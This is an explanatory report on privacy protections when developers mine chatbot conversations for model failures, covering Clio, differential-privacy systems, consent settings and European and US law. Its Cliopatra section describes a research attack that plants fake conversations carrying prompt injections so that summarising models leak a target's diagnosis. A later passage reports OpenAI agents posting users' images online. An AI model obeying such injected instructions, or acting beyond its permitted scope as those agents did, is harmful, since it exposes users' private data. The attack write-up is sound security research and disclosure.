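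These protections removed 22 of the 54 clusters (41%). The missing clusters held only about 7% of the planted strings, so they probably held a similarly small share of the conversations. A developer looking for common topics would lose little, but a rare failure is most likely to be in a small cluster like these.

### Cliopatra, an attack on Clio

Anthropic's audit and CanaryBench both measured accidental leaks. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) studied what someone could learn by deliberately interfering with the analysis. They attacked a local copy of Clio instead of Anthropic's live system. Their targets were 100 medical conversations that Claude had written from synthetic patient records. They added these conversations one at a time to 1,000 real conversations from the public WildChat dataset.

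The attacker wants to learn a particular person's diagnosis. The attacker knows the person's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of 47 possible diseases. They also know which models Clio uses and its minimum cluster size. They can open accounts, submit conversations and read the published cluster descriptions, but can't see other people's conversations.

An attacker submits many fake conversations that resemble the target's. If Clio puts them all in the same cluster, the cluster can reach the minimum size even though it contains only one real person's conversations. The fake conversations also contain instructions to the models that write the summaries and descriptions (prompt injection). These instructions are meant to get the target's diagnosis into the published description.

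The attack works only if the first summary includes the diagnosis, which the attacker doesn't control. Claude 3 Haiku, the model Anthropic originally used for this step, included the diagnosis in its summaries of 49 of the 100 conversations and the person's age in 22. A diagnosis alone doesn't identify anyone, so including it isn't clearly a mistake. Including it becomes a mistake when the attacker can connect the summary to a person they already know something about.

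Annamalai and colleagues ran Clio with four families of models. For comparison, they had a language model guess each person's diagnosis from their age, gender and symptom, without the cluster descriptions. The model was right 22% of the time.

| Models running Clio | Fake conversations joined the target's cluster | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 43% | 39% |
| Llama | 52% | 42% |
| Gemma | 46% | 44% |
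| Qwen | 89% | 81% |

These success rates include some guesses, because an attacker who found nothing in the descriptions guessed as the baseline did. A more cautious attacker could choose to answer only when a description matched the target and named a disease. This attacker gave 17 answers with Claude, all correct, and 65 with Qwen, about 98% of them correct. The paper's headline figure of "up to 65%" comes from models that Anthropic does not use in Clio.

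Knowing five of the target's symptoms instead of one helped the cautious attacker, which got answers for 26% of the targets when Clio ran on Claude. That share fell to 8% with 10,000 conversations and 2% with 100,000, because the fake conversations were less likely to be grouped with the target's in a larger dataset. Both answers at 100,000 were correct, although guessing from the five symptoms would have been right about half the time for those targets. With only two successes in 100, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

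Sampling makes the attack even harder. If Clio analysed one conversation in 100, the target's conversation would have a 1% chance of being sampled, and the attacker would need about 100 times as many fake conversations. Annamalai and colleagues accept that this could mean inserting millions of conversations, but they point to claims that malicious actors already do so routinely.

### Anthropic's response

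Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic. They say the company replied promptly, commented on the attack's feasibility, and acknowledged the overall risk. It said it was exploring better filters for sensitive content in both the summaries and the cluster descriptions, and tighter limits on access to Clio. The researchers doubt this will be enough, because filters make mistakes and an attacker can disguise the leaked information. In one version of their attack, the description looked like an ordinary request about a research paper.

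In August 2026, Anthropic presented a pilot programme that lets outside researchers use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, and published cluster descriptions from it. Anthropic reported that an outside team tested the tool's privacy and was "unable to reidentify any users or find any violation of our threat model". Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit left out a plausible attack, in which an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, learns what a study will examine and submits conversations designed to influence it.

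The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines writes in *Research highlight* that experts have known for decades that minimum group sizes don't protect privacy against people who can add their own records. He also reports that the models Annamalai and colleagues used to check the descriptions rated the privacy risk as low and missed the attack. But he thinks Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, since Anthropic analysed only a sample and wasn't publishing the data. He wrote this before the pilot, which weakens only the second reason.

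When a developer uses clusters to find its own model's failures, the danger to users depends mostly on who can read the cluster descriptions. An attacker who plants conversations learns nothing from doing so without seeing the descriptions. If the developer publishes them, anyone who submitted conversations, including an attacker, may be able to read them.

### How Urania provides a guarantee

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that groups conversations with differential privacy. As in Clio, a model summarises each conversation and software turns the summary into an embedding. Urania then finds the cluster centres with an algorithm that adds noise. It also adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that appear too small.

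For each remaining cluster, a model reads a sample of the conversations and chooses up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones. Another model writes the cluster's description from these keywords, without seeing any conversation.

This last restriction protects against attacks like Cliopatra. A fake conversation can influence which keywords a model chooses, but it can't pass instructions or a stranger's words to the model that writes the description. The restriction also makes the guarantee easier to prove, because further processing of a differentially private result can't weaken its protection unless it uses the original data again. Google's Knop and Liu (2025) explain in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that the privacy losses from separate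 steps add up. Two analyses of the same conversations, each with an ε of 1, therefore have a combined ε of 2.

Knop and Liu also write that the guarantee makes it "impossible" for the model to reveal sensitive data. This claim is too strong when ε is large, because differential privacy limits how much the probability of a result can change but does not rule out any result.

The protection reduces accuracy considerably. Urania measures this by comparing the topics in its descriptions with those from a simplified version of Clio, using public chatbot conversations. The values of ε below are the total privacy loss across all the steps.

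| Total ε | Share of topics recovered | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | Not stated |
| 17 | 72% | About 3,700 |
| 14 | 46% | About 3,300 |
| 8 | 27% | Not stated |
| 5 | 8% | About 300 |

Even at an ε of 5, which allows a 10% suspicion to rise to 94%, Urania missed 92% of the topics. Its descriptions could also be vague. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", perhaps because "Russian" was not on its list of keywords. Judge models still chose Urania's descriptions over the simplified Clio's 62–70% of the time, but when they scored the descriptions separately, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

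The researchers also tested whether someone could tell from the descriptions if a sensitive conversation was in the data. Urania scored 0.53 and the simplified Clio 0.58, where 0.5 is random guessing. With 200 runs, half of them containing the conversation, this gap could easily be due to chance. The test also used an ε of 21, which gives only a very loose formal guarantee. Better evidence comes from Annamalai and colleagues, who also tried their attack on Urania. Desfontaines reports that Urania resisted it much better than Clio did, even with an ε of 25. This suggests that noise and a fixed list of keywords can help in practice even when the formal guarantee is this loose.

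### Private analysis of Gemini conversations

Google has since used Urania on a much larger scale. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations from early 2026 in which people used Gemini to create or edit images. It reports about 800 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04, excluding clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. Some cluster descriptions are quite specific, such as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores".

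This strong protection is possible partly because the clusters were large, with up to about 2,500 conversations on average. Noise that changes a count by two or three greatly distorts a count of five but hardly affects a count of 2,500. Tucker-Ray and colleagues also took a random sample, which strengthens the guarantee because a conversation outside the sample can't affect the results. For example, if each conversation has a 1% chance of selection, an analysis with an ε of 1.6 has an overall ε of about 0.04.

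The study measured one possible sign of model failures, though it wasn't looking for them. In conversations about viral trends, users were about twice as likely to start over with nearly the same prompt as to ask for a small change. A company can therefore measure such signs without anyone reading a conversation.

Urania's guarantee applies to each conversation, not each user. If someone discusses the same illness in 30 conversations, their combined limit is 30 times ε. With Google's ε of 0.04, that is 1.2, which is still fairly good protection. With an ε of 5, it is 150, which is practically none.

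### Counting failures that already have names

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes DP-SPIN, a system that protects each user. It starts with a list of concepts that doesn't come from the private data and assigns each text to a few of them, with a total weight of at most 1. It then adds up each user's contributions and scales them down if they exceed a limit, so a person with 30 conversations can count for no more than a person with one. Finally, it adds noise and publishes a "semantic plan", which lists the leading concepts and their approximate totals. A language model can write a report from the plan, and a separate check rejects any claim that the plan doesn't support.

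In tests on consumer complaints, product reviews and restaurant reviews, the versions of DP-SPIN that added noise to every total usually kept most of the leading concepts' weight. But when Razeghi planted a rare concept in the data, it seldom appeared in the plan. DP-SPIN also can't discover concepts that aren't on its list, and Razeghi did not test it on chatbot conversations.

DP-SPIN therefore has more in common with a failure classifier than with Clio, and protecting privacy for this purpose can require very little loss of accuracy. Suppose a developer finds 35 cases of a known failure in 100,000 conversations. With an ε of 1, the noise would typically change the count by one or two. The developer would hardly notice this, because the count would already vary by about six from one random sample to the next. The developer would have to publish the count even when the failure wasn't among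 the most common, but this wouldn't weaken the protection if the system had already added noise to every count.

Urania and DP-SPIN control what information the analysis releases, but the company still holds the original conversations. Google has also worked on running such analyses inside secure hardware, where a processor isolates the data from the machine's operators and lets outsiders verify which program is running. This can stop an employee from reading the conversations during the analysis. It doesn't make the published results safe, so a company would still need to protect them with a minimum group size or differential privacy.

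### What privacy costs in missed failures

Anthropic doesn't publish Clio's minimum cluster size, but 50 is a reasonable example because Google used it for the Gemini study. To collect 50 cases of a failure that occurs in 35 of every 100,000 conversations, a developer needs on average

50 / 0.00035 ≈ 143,000 conversations.

Finding 50 cases of a failure that occurs once in a million conversations takes 50 million conversations on average. Because the number of cases varies by chance, a developer with 143,000 conversations would find at least 50 cases of a failure that occurs once in about 2,860 conversations only about half the time. A 95% chance would take nearly 180,000 conversations.

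These figures assume that every case lands in one cluster. If the software grouped conversations by topic and the cases were spread evenly over 100 topics, each topic would need its own 50 cases, which would take about 14 million conversations. Grouping conversations by how the reply went wrong therefore also helps privacy, because a developer can find the same failure with a much smaller sample.

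A large company can often meet these requirements. Running Clio on 50 million conversations would cost about $24,400 at the rate Anthropic estimated in 2024. A shop whose assistant has 2,000 conversations a day would need 71 days to collect 143,000 conversations and 68 years to collect 50 million.

Differential privacy also prevents an analysis from reliably finding failures that are too rare. Suppose the analysis would have a one-in-a-million chance of describing a certain failure if no conversation contained it. Each conversation that does contain it can multiply this chance by e^ε at most. To reach a 50% chance of detection, the number of conversations k must satisfy

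k ≥ ln(0.5 / 0.000001) / ε ≈ 13.1 / ε.

This gives at least 14 conversations when ε is 1 and 328 when ε is 0.04. The numbers of conversations needed to collect that many cases on average are:

| Rule | 35 failures per 100,000 | 1 failure per million |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum group of 50 | 143,000 | 50 million |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | At least 40,000 | At least 14 million |
| Differential privacy, ε = 0.04 | At least 940,000 | At least 328 million |

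The figures for differential privacy are lower bounds, and real systems need more. Urania's loss of topics suggests that they may need far more.

Rules that hide small groups of users do the most harm when a failure is rare and serious. If a model gives dangerous medical advice to three people, these rules will hide all three cases. A developer can still search for such cases without the rules, as Anthropic does in its safety investigations, and let only a few authorised people see the results. It can then describe the failure in general terms to the engineers fixing it. This exposes some users' conversations to a few employees, which may be justified for dangerous advice but is harder to defend for a minor fault such as an overused word.

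### What a trained model can repeat

A model can repeat passages from its training data, including some that rarely appear there. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-2 generate a large amount of text, selected 1,800 passages they suspected were copied from its training data, and confirmed that 604 were. The copied text included names, phone numbers, email addresses and chat-room conversations, some of which appeared in only one training document.

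That text came from the first stage of training, on web pages, whereas developers usually fix failures in post-training. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero et al., 2025) recovered considerable amounts of post-training data from openly available models, including data from reinforcement learning. It counted a passage as recovered if its embedding was very similar to that of a training example. Matching the text itself would have found less than a tenth as much, so a company that searches only for exact copies could seriously underestimate how much its model has memorised. The experiments show that a developer can't assume post-training is safe, but they didn't use private customer conversations, so they don't show how often a commercial chatbot repeats its users' words.

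How much of users' text reaches the model depends on how the developer builds the training data. Correcting recorded replies carries the most risk, because the user's message usually goes into the training set. Rewarding replies that users liked also carries risk, because those replies can contain users' text. If a coding assistant repeats part of a company's private program in an edit and the programmer keeps the edit, the reward makes the model more likely to produce that code again.

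Synthetic scenarios carry less risk because nobody needs to copy the user's message. How much less depends on what the scenario is based on. A model that invents a scenario from the summary of a single conversation may keep the details that matter most. In Cliopatra, nearly half of Claude 3 Haiku's summaries still contained the diagnosis. A scenario about a 52-year-old vet with Parkinson's disease would still describe the real user, even if every sentence in it were new.

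Scenarios are safer when the developer writes them from a description of a pattern that many people share, as Anthropic did for its scenarios about relationships. The developer can also change the age, job, place and illness in each scenario, as long as these don't affect the failure.

A developer can get a formal privacy guarantee by writing the scenarios only from a differentially private result, such as Urania's keywords. Further processing can't weaken that result's protection, so the scenarios have the same guarantee, and training on them reveals no more about the original conversations than the result itself could. But the result may be too vague for an engineer to use, as with "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

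The other option is to make the training itself differentially private. At each step, the developer calculates how each example would change the weights, limits the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total. The formula for differential privacy is the same as before, but the published result is now the finished model. The guarantee covers everything the model later writes, including its answers to people trying to extract training data.

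Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights, this way in 2025, using an ε of 2 for each passage of about 1,000 tokens. When the researchers gave it the start of a training passage, they found no sign that it had memorised the rest. But it scored about as well on tests as ordinary models from five years earlier.

Noise does more harm when the training set is small, because fewer examples outweigh it. Targeted training sets often contain only a few thousand examples, and a rare failure may supply only a handful. The model is least likely to learn from these few examples, for the same reason that differential privacy hides a rare failure from an analyst. Limiting the effect of each example also protects people who appear in many examples less, unless the developer sets a limit for each user, as Razeghi does in his analysis.

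A developer can check whether a model has memorised its training data by planting canaries, which are made-up details, in that data. For example, it could add an invented email address containing five random digits and later ask the model to complete it. A model that hadn't memorised the address would guess the digits correctly once in 100,000 attempts. If the model gets them right much more often, it has probably memorised real users' details too. A model that passes may still have memorised other details, particularly ones that a user repeated in many conversations, if the developer planted each canary only once.

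## Which conversations may be used: consent and the law

What a company may do with a conversation depends on what it told the user, which settings the user chose, and the law. The answer can differ for aggregate analysis, human reading, testing a new model, and training. A company can use a conversation in a way the user refused even if nothing in it ever leaks.

### What the training setting controls

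ChatGPT users' main control is a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone". It is on by default for personal accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Turning it off stops OpenAI from training on the user's new conversations, with some exceptions.

The feedback button is one exception to the opt-out. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* warns that if a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, the company may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out. Someone who discusses a divorce for an hour and then gives one clumsy reply a thumbs-down makes the whole conversation available for training. Another exception is Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for more sensitive work. OpenAI may train on Daybreak sessions from personal accounts, even if the user has opted out, to strengthen its safeguards against cyberattacks.

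Anthropic makes a different exception for safety. Its *Is my data used for model training?* says the company may analyse conversations it has flagged for safety review, and train models for its safeguards team on them, whatever the user chose.

People may still read the conversations of users who opt out of training. OpenAI lists four reasons its staff or contractors may read a conversation: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or troubleshoot the product, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out removes only the last reason. The difference between troubleshooting and improvement isn't always clear, since an engineer reading conversations to find out why ChatGPT invents refund rules could plausibly claim to be doing either.

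The setting that lets users opt out of training mostly doesn't cover aggregate analysis. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, says that the company aggregates or de-identifies personal data and uses the result to study how people use its services, to improve them and to do research. The policy doesn't limit this to users who allow training. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes the safeguards on the company's clustering system but mentions no way to opt out of it.

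Company rules barely cover testing. OpenAI cautiously treated it like training in its replay study, using only conversations from people who allowed model improvement. A company could instead argue that replaying a conversation is research, or part of maintaining a safe product, and that the user's training setting doesn't apply.

### Current rules at four services

The Claude column also covers Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when people use it through a personal account. The Gemini column gives Google's rules as of 2025, which may have changed.

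| | ChatGPT | Codex | Claude | Gemini (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on personal accounts | On by default | On by default; separate setting for the full coding environment | User must choose; the 2025 pop-up was preset to on | On by default for adults |
| Business and API data | Not used unless the organisation opts in | Same as ChatGPT | Not used unless the customer opts in or sends feedback | Workspace data not used without permission |
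| Temporary chats | Not used for training; kept up to 30 days | None listed | Not used for training | Not used for training; kept up to 72 hours |
| Feedback button | Whole conversation may be used, even after opting out | Same as ChatGPT | Whole conversation kept up to 5 years and may be used | Conversation sent with feedback may be used |
| Retention | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; de-identified copies can remain | OpenAI's general policy applies | 5 years with training allowed, 30 days without | 18 months by default; up to 3 years if a person has reviewed it |

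The separate Codex setting controls whether OpenAI can train on additional context from the environment in which the agent works. Changing the ChatGPT switch does not affect it, so a programmer who has opted out of training in ChatGPT still has to check the Codex setting.

A business customer's permission also isn't the same as its users'. The owner of an API account can share evaluation and fine-tuning data with OpenAI from some or all of the organisation's projects. If the shop with the invented refund policy did this, the woman asking about headphones might never have heard of OpenAI. Whether she should have been told is largely a matter between her and the shop.

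Deletion periods affect what a developer can repair. The headphone customer complained after three weeks. With a 30-day limit, the developer would have nine days left to find and examine the original conversation. If she had waited another two weeks, it would already have been deleted. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company exempts flagged conversations from the limit and keeps them for up to two years, and their safety scores for up to seven.

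### Anthropic's change in 2025

*Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025) reports that Anthropic did not train on consumers' chats before August 2025. Anthropic then announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it would begin training on chats and coding sessions from users who allowed it, and keep their data for five years instead of 30 days. The change did not affect business and API customers.

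Anthropic accurately described this as giving users a choice, but existing users had to make that choice by a deadline to keep using Claude. They saw the choice in a pop-up, while new users choose when they sign up. Early reports gave the deadline as 28 September, but Anthropic's announcement now gives 8 October.

The pop-up's design made allowing training much easier than refusing it. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* describes a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training that was already on, so a hurried user who clicked the button allowed training. The law firm Goldfarb told its clients in *Updates to Anthropic’s Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that Anthropic could now use their data by default. The market research company eMarketer objected that the preset switch put the burden on users, and warned that people might feel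 misled if they accepted without realising how long Anthropic would store their data.

The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats, but Anthropic says that the data it may use from a resumed chat includes the entire conversation. If someone wrote to Claude about a miscarriage in March 2025, when the company did not train on chats, and asked one more question in the same conversation in November, the March messages would seem to be included, though they would not have been if the person had started a new chat.

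### American limits on changing the terms

The distinction between old and new data matters legally in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, has long treated some retroactive changes to privacy promises as both. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then rented it to marketers and rewrote its policy to allow this. The FTC argued that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair, and Gateway Learning settled.

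In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms to allow training on existing data could be unfair or deceptive. The warning isn't a binding rule, and a change that every user sees in a pop-up is arguably not a quiet one. Anthropic avoided most of this problem by not training on old chats unless the user returned to them. It is less clear whether continuing an old chat is enough to show that the user agrees to training on its earlier messages.

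The FTC can also require a company to delete a model, which goes beyond what users can do through their own settings. In a 2021 settlement, it required the photo-storage company Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models developed with users' photos, after alleging that Everalbum had misled people about the feature and about deleting their data. Deleting a model is a severe penalty for a company that makes one small product, and it would be far more severe for a company whose entire business runs on one large model, so regulators may be reluctant to ask for it.

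### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for every use of personal data, and consent is one of the six it recognizes. Consent must be an informed and active choice, so a box ticked in advance doesn't count. A setting that is on by default would therefore be poor evidence of consent.

In its European policy, OpenAI relies on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for training, which doesn't require the user's consent. The company must have a lawful interest, the use must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh it. These people can object, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. A European who leaves the ChatGPT switch on is therefore legally someone who has not objected to training, rather than someone who has consented to it.

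The necessity test could limit how a developer fixes failures. If invented scenarios correct a failure as well as copied conversations do, the developer has a weaker argument that the copies are necessary. Anthropic's work on relationship advice suggests that invented scenarios can help, but nobody has compared the two methods closely enough to settle a legal dispute.

The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, religion, sexuality and some other subjects. To use it, a company needs explicit consent or another specific exception in addition to a legitimate interest. The vet who asked about Parkinson's disease gave a chatbot this sort of information. Filters can remove her name fairly reliably, but her diagnosis is harder to remove because the conversation is about it.

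The GDPR also has a purpose limitation rule, under which a company has to specify why it is collecting data and can't later use the data for an incompatible purpose. If it tells users from the start that it trains on chats, training is one of the original purposes. If it collected the chats under a promise not to train, it has a much weaker case for training on them later. Statistics and scientific research generally count as compatible purposes if the company applies suitable safeguards, which helps aggregate analysis more than it helps training.

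The company's choice of legal basis can also decide whether a user has a right to object. OpenAI's European policy bases analysis of how people use its services on its contract with the user, and bases service improvement and research on legitimate interests. Users have a right to object to processing based on legitimate interests, but not to processing based on a contract. Counting how often ChatGPT invents facts could fit either description, so a user's right to object to the count may depend on whether OpenAI calls it research or usage analysis.

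### The European Data Protection Board's opinion

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed AI models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The opinion guides the regulators but is not a court judgement.

The Board concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, or of getting the data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Regulators have to assess this case by case. Anthropic emphasises in *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* that models learn patterns and "do not store text like a database". That describes weights fairly, but models can still repeat passages from their training data, so it doesn't establish whether a particular model is anonymous.

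The Board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training, and listed measures that would strengthen a company's case. These include an unconditional opt-out offered before training begins, and a reasonable delay between collecting data and training on it, to give people time to object. The delay conflicts with fast retraining. Cursor can train a new version of its model on a user's reaction within hours, so a programmer who accidentally pastes a client's records into the editor would have little time to object. A month's delay would give people time but remove most of the benefit of fresh data. The Board didn't make the delay compulsory, and a company might compensate with strict filtering or by training only on whether users kept an edit.

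If a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators can order it to delete the data or even the model. But the Board also said that if the model is anonymous, the GDPR would not apply to its later use. A company therefore has a strong reason to show that its model reveals nothing about the people in the training data.

Italy's regulator has taken the strictest action against OpenAI so far, fining it €15 million, including €9 million for processing data without an adequate legal basis (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). OpenAI said at the time that it would appeal, and a court could interpret the law differently from the regulator.

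The law may become more favourable to developers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would state explicitly that a company can rely on legitimate interests to develop AI. The usual balancing of interests would still apply, and people would have an unconditional right to object. The amendments would also add a limited exception for sensitive information that remains in training data despite efforts to remove it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the amendments before they take effect. OpenAI's policy of August 2026 relies on the existing provision for legitimate interests.

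### Contractors who read ChatGPT conversations

In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate ChatGPT's replies. Cox, who writes for the news site 404 Media, had seen internal documents and some of the prompts. The contractors were helping to make the chatbot less sycophantic and less inclined to present itself as human. They sometimes saw entire conversations, including sensitive personal details. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users did not know people were reading them.

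OpenAI's rules largely support Cox's report. OpenAI states on a help page that outside service providers may read content to improve its models, unless the user has opted out, and that it may send them "select portions of content" for annotation. But the page describes a "limited number" of authorised people, so a reader might not expect hundreds of contractors to read whole conversations. The European policy, updated three weeks before the report, is vaguer. Its list of service providers includes hosting companies, payment processors and web analytics, but doesn't specifically mention people who rate replies.

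The contractors did not see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information before they read anything, though its documentation says the filter can miss uncommon identifiers. According to Constantin, the contractors could sometimes see a summary of the user's stored memories, including past uses of the chatbot and where the person might live. Someone reading about a vet with Parkinson's disease would learn more about who she is from a memory of the region where she lives than from her username.

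Constantin argues that a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court, *EDPS v SRB*, settles an important part of the matter. The court held that when a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it. This duty applies if the company can identify those people, even if the recipient can't. Removing usernames before sending conversations to contractors therefore doesn't excuse OpenAI from telling users about the contractors. The ruling doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law, though. The company does disclose that service providers receive data, and a regulator or court would have to decide whether naming a general category in a privacy policy, with more detail on a help page, is enough.

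Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. According to Constantin, it does so for users who have switched the setting on, after removing account identifiers. These users may include people who clicked through the 2025 pop-up without changing the setting.

### Images that OpenAI's agents posted online

OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026 that its AI agents had posted ChatGPT users' uploaded images on image-hosting sites. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that the images came from the company's internal training and testing systems. They were not a model's reproductions of memorised data. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said, "This is not an appropriate use of this data."

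News reports differ on some details. Constantin reports 53 images and Mills 53 instances, while The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) says it is unclear whether the figure counts images or users. The same article describes the links as not publicly accessible. Constantin and Mills write that the links were not publicly listed, which is a weaker claim because anyone who has an unlisted link can normally open it.

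Reporters also described the users' permission differently. The Brussels Times writes that the users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. Mills writes that their data was eligible because they "had not opted out". Mills's wording better fits a setting that is on by default. Some users may have deliberately left it on, but others had probably never opened that menu.

Neither description would cover posting the images online. But allowing training exposes a user to this sort of accident, because it puts copies of their data into systems where experimental agents work. OpenAI had removed account details, and its filter also removes names, contact details and account numbers. These measures don't necessarily help with a photograph, where a face or a street may identify someone. OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people.

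OpenAI also says it can't link the images to accounts. This normally protects privacy, but it means the company can't tell the affected users that their images were online. It had worked with the hosting sites to remove most of the images and was still trying to remove the rest.

### Why opting out does not undo past training

De-identification also makes it hard to withdraw a conversation. OpenAI deletes chats within 30 days of a user's request, except for copies that it has already de-identified and separated from the account. If the company no longer knows which copies came from the user, it can't find and delete them. Opting out of training affects only new conversations.

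Once a developer has trained on a conversation, deleting the text doesn't change the model. Training on one example slightly adjusts a vast number of weights, and later examples adjust the same weights again. No group of weights holds the conversation, so the developer can't simply remove it. The reliable remedy is to retrain from a version that was never trained on the conversation. This is easy for a small model that trains in half an hour, but the developer of a large one would have to repeat weeks of training and every later update, perhaps for one person. Researchers are developing faster methods, known as machine unlearning, but it is difficult to prove that they remove all of a conversation's influence.

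The effect can also pass to later models trained on an older model's replies, as probably happened with OpenAI's goblins. If a user's conversation influenced those replies, some of that influence could remain after the company retired the older model and deleted the original text.

Anthropic promises not to use a deleted conversation in future training, and it accepts that people can ask it to delete personal data from training sets. But in its guidance on personal data, it warns that these rights are limited and that acting on such requests is complex. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use unlawful. Someone who wants to keep a conversation out of training has to decide before the developer uses it, and usually can't know when that will be.

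### When a refused conversation inspires a synthetic scenario

Suppose a man opts out of having his chats used for training, then asks a chatbot whether his girlfriend's silence means that she has lost interest. The chatbot says no, but reverses its answer after he lists six slights. The company later runs an aggregate analysis that includes his conversation, and finds thousands in which the chatbot reverses its answer after a user lists grievances. An engineer reads the description of this pattern and commissions invented conversations that reproduce it, and the company trains its next model on them.

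None of the user's text has entered the training set, so the company has literally kept its promise. OpenAI promises only that it won't use new conversations to train its models. It also says in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that it may use "information and our models" to generate synthetic prompts, which is broad enough to include what it has learned from analyzing conversations.

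The man turned off "Improve the model for everyone", but the company still used his conversation, among thousands of others, to improve the model. Anthropic similarly asks users whether it may use their chats "to improve Claude". Given this wording, an ordinary user could reasonably think that refusing would keep the conversation out of the whole process.

European law doesn't fully settle the case. The GDPR applies to the analysis, because a model had to read the man's conversation, but not to the resulting description of the pattern or the scenarios if the description is truly anonymous. The company needs a legal basis for the analysis and has to tell users about it. It is unclear whether turning off a training switch also counts as an objection to the analysis, so a cautious company would ask users.

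It also matters how much the scenarios depend on him. If the company removed his conversation and found the same pattern in the others, he contributed almost nothing that could be traced to him. But if the engineer worked from a summary of his conversation alone, the company could come close to training on the conversation he withheld. Both cases involve "synthetic data", so a user can't learn much from that term alone.

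A developer could test this by repeating the analysis without conversations from users who had refused training. If the pattern remained, the developer could build its scenarios from the smaller analysis and avoid the dispute. If the pattern disappeared, the fix would depend on the conversations of people who had refused, and the developer would need a better justification than convenience. Preventing dangerous medical advice might be a strong enough reason, but making the chatbot use fewer emojis would not be.

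### Failures hidden in excluded conversations

A developer that respects these choices can't study every conversation. For their replay study, Williams and colleagues excluded people who had refused to let their conversations be used to improve models, as well as temporary chats, employees' conversations, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. They also excluded conversations with attached files, because their software couldn't process them. They caution that their failure rates best represent the conversations that remained.

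OpenAI's study would probably have missed the shop's refund failure. Shops usually build customer assistants through an API, so the study would not have included the shop's conversations. The shop has the log but may lack the tools to analyse it, while OpenAI, which has the tools, doesn't use API data to improve its models by default.

Other gaps arise because people use each setting differently. Users may choose a temporary chat for subjects they find embarrassing or frightening, such as an infection, a debt or thoughts of suicide, so a model that handles those subjects badly could look better than it is. Business accounts probably contain more long documents, spreadsheets and specialised work. The study also lacks attachments, because of a technical limit unrelated to consent, so it would miss a model that misreads a table in a contract. OpenAI partly covered the gap in coding by replaying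 its own employees' agent runs, but they are unlikely to code like a beginner or a hospital's IT department.

The effect on a measured rate is simple to calculate. If a share q of conversations is excluded, and the failure rate is a in the included conversations and b in the excluded ones, the overall rate is

(1 − q)a + qb.

Suppose 20% of conversations are excluded and the model fails in 35 of every 100,000 included replies but 100 of every 100,000 excluded ones. The overall rate is 28 + 20 = 48 in 100,000, so the developer's estimate of 35 is too low by more than a quarter. If the failure occurred only in the excluded conversations, still at 100 in 100,000, the developer would count zero failures, while a model that gives five million replies a day would fail 1,000 times a day. A larger sample would not correct the estimate, because it would still leave out the excluded conversations.

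A developer can look for such failures in several ways without overriding anyone's choice. It can invent test conversations about embarrassing subjects, ask business customers to share selected projects, or give those customers a classifier to run on their own logs and ask only for the count. With the last method, OpenAI could learn how often shops' assistants invent policies without receiving any customer's messages, but the method works only for failures that somebody has already identified.

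### The argument over defaults

The size of these gaps depends partly on how many people opt out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google must know their opt-out rates, but none appears to have published them. Even a rough figure would help outsiders judge how representative a study is and how many people have noticed the setting. A rate of 2% could mean that nearly everyone is content or simply unaware of the setting, and a survey asking users whether they knew about it could help distinguish the two.

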